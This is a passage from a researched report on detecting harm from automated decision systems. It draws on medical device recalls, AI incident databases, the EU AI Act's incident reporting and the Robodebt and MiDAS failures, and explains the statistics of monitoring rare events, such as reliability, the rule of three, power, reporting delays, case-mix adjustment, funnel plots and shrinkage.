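Devices with an entry in at least one source were about ten times as likely to be recalled as devices with none (27% against 2.7%). But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no entry in either source, so an empty record is weak evidence that a device is safe. The entries may also be less useful as a warning than the table suggests, because the study recorded whether a device had any entry by the end of the period, and some entries may have come after the recall. European notices announce corrective actions, so some may have announced the recall itself.

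Statisticians sometimes use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases both have missed. These recalls provide a rough test of the method because the true total, 43 devices, is known. Of the 15 recalled devices with a European notice, 8 were also in MAUDE. If MAUDE had captured the same fraction of all recalled devices, its 14 entries would imply a total of only about 26. The method assumes the two sources pick up devices independently, but here the same devices evidently tended to appear in both.

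Monitoring teams that discard vague reports may lose useful information. Eighteen devices had a report coded as containing insufficient information, and manufacturers recalled nine of them. After adjusting for other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that such devices had about three times the hazard of recall, though with so few recalls the plausible range was 0.9 to 13 times.

### What can be done without a denominator

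Researchers sometimes use relative comparisons when they don't know how often a device is used. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) analyzes 8,617 MAUDE reports on catheters that remove blood clots, which are not AI devices. Because the database has no count of procedures, the study divides events by years of reporting and presents only the relative order of manufacturers and types of problem. It also warns that some manufacturers report more readily than others. Even the order of manufacturers is hard to interpret, because a company that sells ten times as many catheters will tend to have ten times as many events per year at the same level of safety. Comparing types of problem within one company avoids that difficulty, but a broken catheter is easier to blame on the device than a torn blood vessel, so it may be more likely to be reported.

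Public AI incident databases have the same gap and a less regular supply of reports. Two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, rely heavily on news coverage. They can show that a kind of failure has happened, and the number of distinct, verified events is a minimum for how many occurred. A hospital about to buy a triage tool can search them for ways similar tools have failed and add those to its tests. The databases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, rank companies or show that AI is becoming more dangerous, since entries may rise because people use AI more or journalists take more interest in it. The incidents also differ in scale. One entry might describe a single wrongful arrest, and another a benefits system that affected hundreds of thousands of people.

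Governments can get more reports by requiring them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes adverse event reporting as a critical first step toward assessing the benefits and costs of regulation with data. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in employment, credit and law enforcement, to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after they become aware of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for the most disruptive events. They must report once they have established a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one, so the duty depends on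 someone connecting the incident to the system.

December 2027 is the most realistic date for routine reporting under Article 73 to begin. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions not already in force began to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the 2026 amendment postponed them, and Article 73 appears not to have been postponed. However, it concerns only high-risk systems, and the amendment delayed the main rules for those. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and deferred the obligations for many high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some reports will go to the European Commission's AI Office, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says will supervise systems that a company builds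 on its own general-purpose model, as well as those inside very large online platforms.

Article 73 will bring in more reports, but it doesn't require providers to report how many decisions their systems made. The number of reports is likely to jump after December 2027 even if the systems become no more harmful.

### Robodebt

Official inquiries can trace each step of a failure, from the first complaint to the decision to stop. Australia's Robodebt scheme is among the best-documented failures. It used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

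The method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her yearly income is $26,000, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Unless she produced evidence that she hadn't, the department could demand repayment.

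Most of the dates below come from the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme. The 2018 entry comes from The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, which reports the findings of an earlier royal commission. The last entry comes from the government's response to that commission.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
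| 2014 | Legal advice from the Department of Social Services warns that averaging may not be consistent with the law |
| 2015 | The scheme begins as a pilot |
| 6 December 2016 | A member of parliament publicises complaints that his office has received |
| January 2017 | The Department of Human Services pauses the scheme to make improvements |
| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal finds that averaged income is not enough to establish a debt of $7,452 |
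| 7 April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman finds the scheme consistent with the law, and it later resumes |
| 19 April 2017 | Officials prepare a list of ten debt decisions that the tribunal has set aside |
| 20 July 2017 | A leading barrister questions the scheme's legality in a public lecture |
| August 2018 | Outside lawyers' draft advice says that averaging is not permissible, but nobody finalises it |
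| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging are unlawful, and the process stops soon afterwards |
| Mid-2020 | The scheme formally ends |

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could replace a department's decision with its own. The royal commission found 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the debt relied on averaging. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 cases. The department therefore lost on averaging in 79% of the cases that addressed it.

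The losses were a tiny share of all cases, however, so an official who monitored only that share would have had little reason for alarm. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives figures for three successive versions of the scheme that add up to about 1.15 million reviews, so the 431 cases amount to roughly 4 in every 10,000. Not every review led to a debt, but there was still only about one such case for every 900 of the 381,000 people from whom the scheme wrongly recovered money, a total reported in The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

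The tribunal's reasons were much more informative than its reversal rate. A flaw in a rule affects every decision that depends on it, so one well-argued ruling could have led the department to examine the whole scheme. A ruling that only accepted a person's newly found payslips would have been little evidence about anyone else's debt. In a summary of a decision of 15 March 2017, a department lawyer noted that the tribunal had questioned whether averaging complied with the Social Security Act.

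Officials saw these decisions. An internal email in March 2017 had the subject line "A third 'Set Aside' OCI case" (OCI stood for Online Compliance Intervention, an earlier official name of the scheme) and a note that there was now a fourth. In April an official wrote that the department needed "a better feedback loop" and that by not appealing it was accepting the decisions as correct. In May the department's chief counsel received a summary of the ruling of 8 March. According to the summary, there were no grounds for an appeal and the tribunal's second tier would not decide differently. The department would implement the ruling for that person while continuing to use averaging for others.

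The rulings did not have a wider effect, partly because the tribunal's first tier held its hearings in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal by the department would have moved the cases to the second tier and made them public, but it did not appeal. The royal commission found that this shielded the Department of Social Services from adverse publicity.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes a royal commission finding that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions and bringing important ones to senior officials. The manager of the appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read the key 2017 ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 annual decisions. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, although most of the staff presumably had other work.

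The department also had some evidence in its favour. The tribunal's 114 favourable decisions might have suggested that it was divided, but the royal commission found that it had made them without considering the relevant legal provisions. The Ombudsman's approval in April 2017 must have been more reassuring, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official at the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

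A better reporting system would probably not have been enough. Within days, the chief counsel emailed the barrister's criticisms to the head of the Department of Human Services and said that none of them were new. The reply was that the secretary had noted the advice. Terry Carney, the tribunal member who made the ruling of 8 March, told The Canberra Times that middle-level officials had shared his concerns and that more senior people had squashed attempts to act on them. The official running the scheme's rollout testified that in January 2017 she had suggested declaring a major incident so that staff could re-examine the original assumptions, and that her superior angrily refused.

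The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions. Both measures would have helped in 2017, when most of the harm could still have been avoided. About 929,000 of the 1.15 million reviews (81%) were made under the two versions of the scheme that began in early 2017 or later.

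### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It too used fixed rules, not modern machine learning. One rule, similar to Robodebt's, spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter. Until August 2015, the system could find people guilty of fraud without human review.

MiDAS sent questionnaires to people it flagged for possible fraud, often through online accounts they had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If someone didn't reply in time, the system could use the lack of a reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, after the ordinary 30-day appeal period had passed.

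Claimants and their lawyers challenged the system in federal court in April 2015, about 18 months after it began, and the agency stopped the fully automated findings that summer. It later reviewed 22,427 of those findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Unlike appeals, the review included people who had never objected.

In Australia, the department knew about the reversals and carried on. Michigan's agency probably received far fewer reversals than its errors warranted, because many of the people affected didn't know there was anything to appeal. The faulty process that appeals were supposed to expose helped keep the appeal rate low.

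### From single cases to frequencies

Both histories are unusually detailed because the failures were large enough to bring lawsuits and official investigations. The National Anti-Corruption Commission drew on thousands of documents and more than 40 witnesses. An agency that reads its first ten reversals, finds a faulty rule and corrects it within a month will face no inquiry and probably leave no public record. The cases can therefore show how officials miss or ignore a signal, but not how often they do.

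The Commonwealth Ombudsman came a little closer to answering that second question by examining how four Australian agencies used tribunal decisions. Only two had an agency-wide approach to learning from them, and none of the four had published one. The agencies may not be typical, because the Ombudsman chose them partly for their large number of tribunal cases. The study also looked at procedures and did not count missed faults. To estimate how often agencies ignore reversals, researchers would need to list automated systems before anyone knew which would fail, then follow what each agency did with its first reversals.

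## Calculations: how much a low rate can reveal, and how soon

An agency that reads every reversal and incident report still has to decide how many of them point to a problem. Rates vary by chance, and when events are rare, this variation can easily be larger than a real change. The formulas for calculating its size apply to any yes-or-no outcome, including the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, although most of the people who tested them were studying surgeons, doctors and building firms.

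### Comparing sites

Suppose many hospitals use the same AI system, and on average 1% of the decisions end in an incident. The hospitals' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so nearly all of them lie between 0.4% and 1.6%. Chance adds further variation to the measured rates, and it adds more at hospitals that make few decisions. Reliability is the real part of the variation divided by the total:

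reliability = σ² ÷ (σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here σ² is the variance of the true rates between hospitals, *p* is the average rate and *n* is the number of decisions per hospital. In the example, σ² is 0.003², or 0.000009, and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0099. With 1,100 decisions per hospital, the variance due to chance equals the variance between hospitals, so reliability is 0.5. A reliability of 0.7 requires about 2,600 decisions per hospital, and 0.9 requires 9,900. With 100 decisions, reliability is only 0.08.

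*The Reliability of Provider Profiling*, a tutorial on scoring doctors from the research organisation RAND, gives the usual rules of thumb for reliability, which are 0.7 to 0.8 for conclusions about groups and 0.9 for conclusions about individuals. In its calculations, a programme that singles out the quarter of doctors with the best scores at a reliability of 0.7 misses 29% of those who belong in that quarter and wrongly includes 10% of the others. The same percentages apply to a list of the worst quarter if the true rates follow a bell curve. Among 100 hospitals, a list of the worst 25 would then leave out about seven that belong on it and include about seven that don't. At a reliability of 0.9, it would still leave out about four and wrongly include about four.

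The required number of decisions depends heavily on how much the sites differ. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.1 points instead of 0.3, reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take about 23,000 decisions per hospital. *The discriminative power of patient experience surveys* found a similar contrast in real data. Measures on which healthcare providers differed very little needed 569 to 2,516 responses per provider to reach 0.7, while the other measures needed 41 to 193. Low reliability can therefore be good news, because it may mean that all the sites are about equally safe. High reliability doesn't prove that a measure is good, because, according to RAND's tutorial, the "real" differences may be differences between the patients (case mix).

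The formula can also mislead when events are rare, because analysts often replace *p* with each site's own measured rate. A clinic with 20 decisions and no incidents then has a chance variance of zero and a reliability of exactly 1, as Nieser and Harris (2024) point out in *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures*. *Reliability formula*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, avoids this by using the average rate across all hospitals, which would give the clinic a reliability of about 0.02. Nieser and Harris compared 14 ways of estimating reliability on data from American veterans' hospitals. For one measure of suicide prevention, the estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 with all the data, and from 0.35 to 0.62 with a fifth of it (a median of 23 patients per hospital). An organisation that chooses its method after seeing the results could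 therefore pick one that supports the verdict it prefers on a small site.

### No incidents so far

A site with no incidents may just have made too few decisions for one to occur. If the true incident rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no incidents in *n* independent decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. No incidents in 1,000 decisions is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

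Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. They considered it accurate enough for more than 30 patients. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If 50 of the 1,000 decisions concerned people over 85, the upper limit for that group is about 6%.

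Hospitals that have recorded no deaths for an operation may do no better than others afterwards. MDedge's *Hospital mortality reports are not always best measure* describes a comparison of later death rates at these hospitals and all others. The rates were similar for most of the operations. For colon cancer, for example, the rate was 6.0% at hospitals with no earlier deaths and 6.6% at the others. For pancreatic cancer, the hospitals with no earlier deaths had a higher rate, 11.2% against 8.7%, and had also done fewer operations. A hospital with a true death rate of 8.7% has a 40% chance of recording no deaths in ten operations.

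The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far these cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their answer as 275 million miles without a death, which is also the result of dividing 3 by the human rate. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) puts the record of Waymo, a robotaxi company, at 96 million miles with passengers. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to cause about one death, and would cause none about 35% of the time.

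*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to relying on such upper limits because people rarely start from complete ignorance, and a deliberately cautious limit can lead to bad decisions when used in a later calculation. It recommends combining the new data with what was already known. For example, an analyst might expect an incident rate of 0.1% and give that expectation the weight of 2,000 decisions. After 1,000 decisions without an incident, the best estimate would be 0.07% and the upper limit about 0.16%, roughly half of what the rule of three gives. Combining the evidence this way is sensible if the earlier evidence concerns the same system doing the same work, which may not be the case after a major software update. The rule of three has the advantage of not requiring that judgement.

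### Detecting a rise

A monitoring team more often wants to know whether a rate has gone up. Suppose 0.1% of decisions normally end in an incident, and a fault doubles that to 0.2%. The team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fault (its "power"). The standard approximation for the number of decisions is

*n* = [1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

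where *p*₀ is the normal rate, *p*₁ is the raised rate, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The answer is about 8,000 decisions.

The team would expect 8 incidents in 8,000 decisions if nothing was wrong and 16 if the rate had doubled. An alarm set at 13 incidents would catch the doubling 81% of the time and go off falsely 6% of the time. An alarm set at 14 would catch it 73% of the time and go off falsely 3% of the time. Neither alarm meets both targets, and there is no setting between them because incidents come in whole numbers. Fully meeting both targets takes about 9,000 decisions.

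| Rise in the rate | Decisions needed | Time at 500 decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.15% | 28,600 | 57 months |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 16 months |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 2,400 | 5 months |
| 1% to 2% | 790 | 7 weeks |
| 10% to 20% | 70 | 4 days |

At 500 decisions a month, the team needs 16 months of decisions to notice a doubling of the incident rate from 0.1%. If harm takes three months to appear and another two to reach the team, the detection delay is 21 months. By then the site will have made 10,500 decisions, about 21 of which will eventually lead to an incident, half of them because of the fault.

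Even that is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the team knows the normal rate exactly. If the team has to estimate the rate from an equally long period before the fault, it needs about 18,500 decisions in each period, or 37 months before and 37 after. If people report only a quarter of the incidents, it needs about four times as many decisions. Checking the total every month and stopping at the first high count would raise the false-alarm risk above 5%, a problem that control charts are designed to handle.

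### Surgery and construction

Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004), in *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality*, calculated how many cases a hospital would need for a doubled death rate to be noticeable, and compared the results with the number of operations American hospitals perform. They studied seven operations for which a government agency had endorsed death rates as a measure of quality. The formula above reproduces their figures. Heart bypass surgery needed 219 cases, and 90% of the hospitals that performed it did that many in three years. Brain surgery needed only 64, because about 11% of patients died, but only a third of hospitals did that many. Hip replacement, with a death rate of 0.3%, needed 2,668 cases, and fewer than 1% of hospitals had them. For six of the seven operations, most hospitals could have had twice the normal death rate without their figures reliably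 showing it.

Small practices have the same difficulty with much more common outcomes. According to MDedge's *Most Practices Too Small for Performance Assessment*, fewer than 2% of American primary care practices had enough patients for a reliable assessment against national benchmarks of quality and cost.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) in construction. TRIR is the number of work injuries and illnesses serious enough to require, for example, a day off or treatment beyond first aid, per 200,000 hours worked, about a year's work for 100 full-time workers. Clients use it to choose contractors and companies use it to reward managers, and it is often reported to one or two decimal places. A firm with one injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.0, but the 95% confidence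 interval for its true rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66. To narrow that interval to between 0.95 and 1.05, a firm with the same TRIR would need about 300 million hours, or 150,000 people working for a year.

Hallowell and colleagues also compare two invented firms. One had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a TRIR of 1.4, and the other had 24 in 6 million hours, a TRIR of 0.8. The first firm's rate is nearly twice the second's, but if the two were equally safe, the first would still have 7 or more of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time.

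The study's best-known finding, based on 15 years of records from ten construction firms, is that TRIR is "96-98% random". This means the best statistical model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. This percentage doesn't measure reliability, and it is easy to read too much into it. If a firm's true injury rate never changed, its monthly figures would be unpredictable, but its ten-year average would describe its safety well. Hallowell and colleagues found that the rate began to have reasonable predictive power after about 100 months of data. The reported size of the dataset is also wrong, because 3.26 trillion working hours would require the ten firms to have employed about 109 million full-time workers. The confidence intervals don't depend on the dataset, so they are the sounder part of the case against TRIR.

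### Outcomes that are still pending

The most recent months nearly always look better than they are, because some of their outcomes have not arrived. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials every month, and reviewers eventually reverse 60 of them. They decide 10% of those reversals in the month of the denial, 30% in each of the next two months, 20% in the third and the last 10% in the fourth. On 30 June the insurer's records look like this:

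| Month of denial | Reversals so far | Apparent reversed share | Fraction expected by now | Corrected reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 60 | 6.0% | 100% | 60 |
| March | 54 | 5.4% | 90% | 60 |
| April | 42 | 4.2% | 70% | 60 |
| May | 24 | 2.4% | 40% | 60 |
| June | 6 | 0.6% | 10% | 60 |

The third column seems to show a 90% improvement since February, although nothing has changed. If the June denials had been twice as bad, the records would show 12 reversals, or 1.2%, and June would still look like the best month of the year. The reversal rate, which divides reversals by the appeals the insurer has already decided, is less predictable than the reversed share. It may make recent months look worse if reviewers settle the obvious mistakes first.

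The insurer can avoid the illusion by counting reversals in the month when the reviewer made them. Each month's total is then complete, but it mixes denials from five different months. If a software update on 1 June doubled the number of denials that reviewers would eventually reverse, the June total would rise only from 60 to 66. The total would also be 66 if the insurer instead issued twice as many denials and the usual share were eventually reversed, and the insurer would then report that reversals had fallen to 3.3% of denials. Counting by the date of the original decision separates the old software's decisions from the new software's.

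The insurer can then correct for the delay by dividing each month's reversals by the fraction it expects to have arrived (last column of the table). The corrected figure for June is very uncertain because it is based on only six reversals. Chance alone makes anything from about 22 to 131 plausible, compared with 43 to 81 for April. The correction also assumes that reviewers work at their usual pace. If a backlog at the appeals office means that only 20% of May's reversals have arrived instead of the expected 40%, the corrected figure for May will be half what it should be, and the insurer could mistake the backlog for an improvement in the decisions.

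A simpler approach is to compare each month's denials at the same age, for instance by counting only reversals made within 60 days of the denial. This requires no estimate of the missing cases, but a change in the reviewers' pace can still distort the comparison, which also leaves out slow appeals. In Medicare Advantage, an appeal can last more than a year, and the slow ones may well include the hardest disputes.

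### Watching many groups at once

An AI system can get worse for one group of people while its overall figures barely move, so monitoring teams have good reason to look at subgroups. But each test adds a risk of a false alarm. A team that watches 20 subgroups, with a 5% risk for each, will average one false alarm per round even if nothing is wrong. If the subgroups are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any round is 64%. With monthly rounds, the team would investigate about 12 false alarms a year and might soon stop taking alarms seriously.

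The usual remedy is to divide the 5% among the 20 tests, so that each has a false-alarm risk of 0.25%. This lowers the power, so detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 16,000 decisions in each subgroup instead of 8,000. If a site's 500 monthly decisions are spread evenly, each subgroup gets 25 a month, and the wait is 53 years instead of 27. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* found a similar limitation. With a false-alarm risk of 0.1%, a surgeon who does 50 of these operations a year would stand out only if their patients died at more than five times the average rate.

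A team can also respond to a first alarm by checking a second, separate batch of decisions, and act only if the same subgroup triggers an alarm again. This reduces the expected number of false alarms from 1 to 0.05 for each pair of rounds. Because the second batch takes as long to collect as the first, this works best for common outcomes that arrive quickly.

### Ways to recover power

Even with these numbers, an organisation can still monitor outcomes by pooling data from its sites, waiting longer or counting a more common event. MDedge's *Most practices found too small assessment* describes Donald Berwick's reply to the study of primary care practices. Berwick, a health policy expert, argued for combining data from all insurers and using measures that apply across medical conditions, so that each doctor's figures would draw on more patients.

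Pooling data across sites speeds up detection when a fault affects all of them. Ten sites with 500 decisions a month each would together reach 8,000 decisions in about seven weeks, instead of the 16 months one site would need. This suits software, since a bad update often reaches every site at once. But if the incident rate doubles at only one of the ten sites, the pooled rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, and detecting that increase takes about 640,000 decisions, or more than ten years, much longer than if the affected site were monitored separately.

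*Are Mortality Rates for Different Operations Related?* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2006) examined whether a death rate that pools different kinds of cases is still informative about each kind, using 11 high-risk operations. *Composite Measures For Predicting Surgical Mortality In The Hospital* (Dimick, Staiger and colleagues, 2009) combined each hospital's deaths with the number of operations it performed. For all six operations studied, this composite predicted later death rates better than either measure alone. Such a measure relies partly on what is generally true of busy hospitals, as shrinkage relies on the overall average, so it can be unfair to a small hospital that is excellent.

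Longer windows include more decisions, but not always enough. *Assessment of variation in 30‐day mortality following cancer surgeries among older adults* found that a quarter of American hospitals had performed fewer than ten cancer operations on the Medicare patients in its data over three years. A long window also makes a recent fault harder to detect, because it includes months before the fault began. Suppose the team in the earlier example checks the last 16 months and raises an alarm if it finds 13 or more incidents. If the rate doubled halfway through the window, the expected number of incidents is 12, and the chance of an alarm is only 42%. The window may also span several versions of the software.

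More common outcomes give results sooner. CleanTechnica considered Waymo's reductions in serious injuries to be real when its cars had driven far too little for anyone to judge deaths. But a more common outcome may have different causes from the rarer one. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between construction firms' recordable injury rates and their fatalities, and concluded that a falling recordable injury rate is no evidence of a falling risk of death. Deaths are so rare that they could have missed a weak association, and the doubts about their dataset apply here too. Still, a firm that wants to use minor injuries as a stand-in for deaths would need evidence that the two rise and fall together.

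Monitoring a more common outcome can even slow detection if the fault affects only a small share of the cases. In English breast screening, a doubling of clear misses would raise the interval-cancer rate only from 3.0 to 3.2 per 1,000 women, and detecting that increase would take about 470,000 women. Counting only the clear misses would take about 40,000. A clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would need 94 years to screen the larger number and eight to screen the smaller, plus three years in either case for the last interval cancers to appear.

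## Case-mix adjustment: methods and tests on hospital data

Collecting more decisions reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't make two organisations' cases alike. In the inspector general's figures, insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Suppose two contractors each have 1,000 appealed denials, match those rates exactly, and differ only in the services they handle.

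| | Contractor A | Contractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing appeals | 900 | 300 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation appeals | 100 | 700 |
| Observed reversals | 855 + 43 = 898 | 285 + 301 = 586 |
| Reversal rate | 90% | 59% |
| Expected reversals | 898 | 586 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The expected number of reversals is the number each contractor would have if every appeal had the average chance of reversal for its service. The observed-to-expected ratio is 1.00 for both contractors, so the 31-point gap between their reversal rates is entirely due to case mix.

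The ratio can also show a difference that the raw rate hides. Suppose a third contractor has B's mix of services, but insurers reverse 97% of its skilled nursing denials and 50% of its rehabilitation denials. Although its reversal rate of 64% is far below A's, its ratio is 1.09.

When an outcome is very common, the ratio of observed to expected rates cannot rise far above 1. With an expected rate of 95%, no contractor's ratio can exceed 100 ÷ 95, or 1.05. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed skilled nursing denials, which gives a ratio of only 1.02. If one instead counts the denials that insurers upheld, the same data give 3% against an expected 5%, a ratio of 0.60. Comparing odds avoids this problem, because the odds differ by the same factor whichever outcome one counts. Here, odds of 97 to 3 are about 1.7 times odds of 95 to 5.

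### Direct and indirect standardisation

The method in the table is indirect standardisation, which applies average rates to a unit's own cases. Direct standardisation instead applies the unit's own rates to a common mix of cases. If that mix is half skilled nursing and half rehabilitation, A and B both have a standardised reversal rate of 69%.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose that insurers start to reverse 60% of both contractors' rehabilitation denials instead of 43%, while skilled nursing stays at 95%. A then has 915 reversals and an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.02, and B has 705 and a ratio of 1.20. B looks much worse, although the two still have identical reversal rates for each service. Direct standardisation gives both of them 77.5%. *Differences in case-mix can influence the comparison of standardised mortality ratios* (Manktelow, Evans and Draper) found, using data from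 children's intensive care, that case mix can distort such comparisons even when the risk adjustment is optimal. Strictly, an observed-to-expected ratio compares a unit with the average for its own case mix, not with another unit.

Direct standardisation needs a reliable rate for every kind of case, which soon becomes impractical. Five factors with four levels each make 1,024 combinations. *Direct risk standardisation* examined 146 English hospitals and found that every one had no patients in some combinations. The weights for the combinations should add up to 1, but for many hospitals the usable weights added up to less than 0.8. Two of the eight worst hospitals under conventional direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 when the researchers standardised by predicted risk instead.

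### Expected rates from a regression

A regression avoids the empty combinations by estimating the effect of each factor across all cases. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, used one for heart surgery at a British centre. They fitted it to 2,218 operations from 1992 and 1993, in which 143 patients died within 30 days. The model was

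ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = −3.68 + 0.077 × Parsonnet score

where *p* is the patient's risk of death and the Parsonnet score combines facts known before the operation, such as age, diabetes and kidney function. (The paper prints the coefficient as 0.77, but only 0.077 reproduces its results.) A patient with a score of 0 has a risk of 2.5%, one with a score of 50 has a risk of 54%, and one with the highest score, 71, has a risk of 86%. Adding up the predicted risks of a surgeon's patients gives the surgeon's expected number of deaths.

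The reference period matters as much as the factors. Steiner and colleagues fitted the model to data from the first two years and judged later operations against it. If they had refitted it every year, a gradual decline in performance across the whole centre would have raised the expected deaths along with the observed ones. Similarly, if every insurer installed the same faulty AI system and a regulator compared each of them with that year's average, all the ratios of observed to expected outcomes would stay near 1.

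### Funnel plots

Even a perfectly adjusted ratio varies by chance, especially for small units. *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (Spiegelhalter, 2004) recommended a graph that shows how much variation to expect. Each unit is a point, with its ratio on the vertical axis and its expected number of events on the horizontal axis. Two curves around the horizontal line at 1 mark the range that chance alone would usually produce. For rare events, the 95% limits are roughly 1 ± 1.96/√*E*, where *E* is the expected number. The limits narrow from 0.38 and 1.62 for a unit with 10 expected events to 0.80 and 1.20 for one with 100, and 0.94 and 1.06 for one with 1,000, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

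That formula is wrong for reversals, because they are not rare. Applied to Contractor A, it would treat anything from 839 to 957 reversals as normal. The correct variance is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the appeals, which gives limits of 882 and 914. A monitoring team using the rare-event formula would therefore miss an unusually high count such as 940.

A point can fall outside the limits by chance. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2012), Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues plotted the change in infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, at 168 English hospital trusts (NHS organisations that run one or more hospitals). Sixteen trusts lay outside the 95% limits, when about eight would be expected to by chance alone.

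Adjusted comparisons often show implausibly many outliers because the adjustment has missed something. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a software tutorial, plots patients' length of stay at 54 Arizona hospitals. With standard 99% limits, 25 are outliers. Widening the limits to allow for the extra variation, which statisticians call overdispersion, leaves nine. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's assessment of university research, describes limits that stop narrowing as units get larger. If imperfect adjustment typically shifts a ratio by 0.1 in either direction, the limits for a unit with 1,000 expected events widen from 0.94–1.06 to about 0.79–1.21.

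Wider limits prevent many pointless investigations, but using them means assuming that the unexplained variation is harmless. If many of the Arizona hospitals were keeping patients too long, the correction would have hidden some of these hospitals.

Adjustment can change most of the list of outliers. *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance* compared deaths within 30 days of a hip fracture at Dutch hospitals. Nine hospitals had unusually high death rates before adjustment and eight had them afterwards, but only three were on both lists.

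### Shrinkage

A funnel plot leaves a small unit's rate as it is and widens the limits around it. Shrinkage moves the rate itself towards the average, by an amount that depends on its reliability:

shrunken rate = reliability × own rate + (1 − reliability) × average rate

In the earlier example, hospitals have an average incident rate of 1%, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A hospital with 3 incidents in 100 decisions has a measured rate of 3% but a reliability of only 0.08, so its shrunken rate is about 1.2%. A hospital with 297 incidents in 9,900 decisions has the same measured rate but a reliability of 0.9, so its shrunken rate is 2.8%.

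Without shrinkage, a unit that returns to normal after an unusually good or bad year will tend to look as if it has changed. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give the example of the Taunton and Somerset trust, which had 37 MRSA cases in one year and 23 in the next. The government based the trust's reduction targets on the 23. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its target three years running. An insurer could make the same mistake by comparing a new AI system with the old system's results from one lucky quarter.

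Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average but less accurate for unusual units. A small clinic with a terrible system will look nearly normal until it has made many more decisions, so its staff should still read the individual incident reports.

### Cumulative sum charts

Steiner and Woodall (2016) point out in *Debate* that gathering data over a period for a funnel plot can delay detection of a change. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is updated after every case. Steiner and colleagues designed a version that adjusts for each patient's risk and detects a doubling of the odds of a bad outcome.

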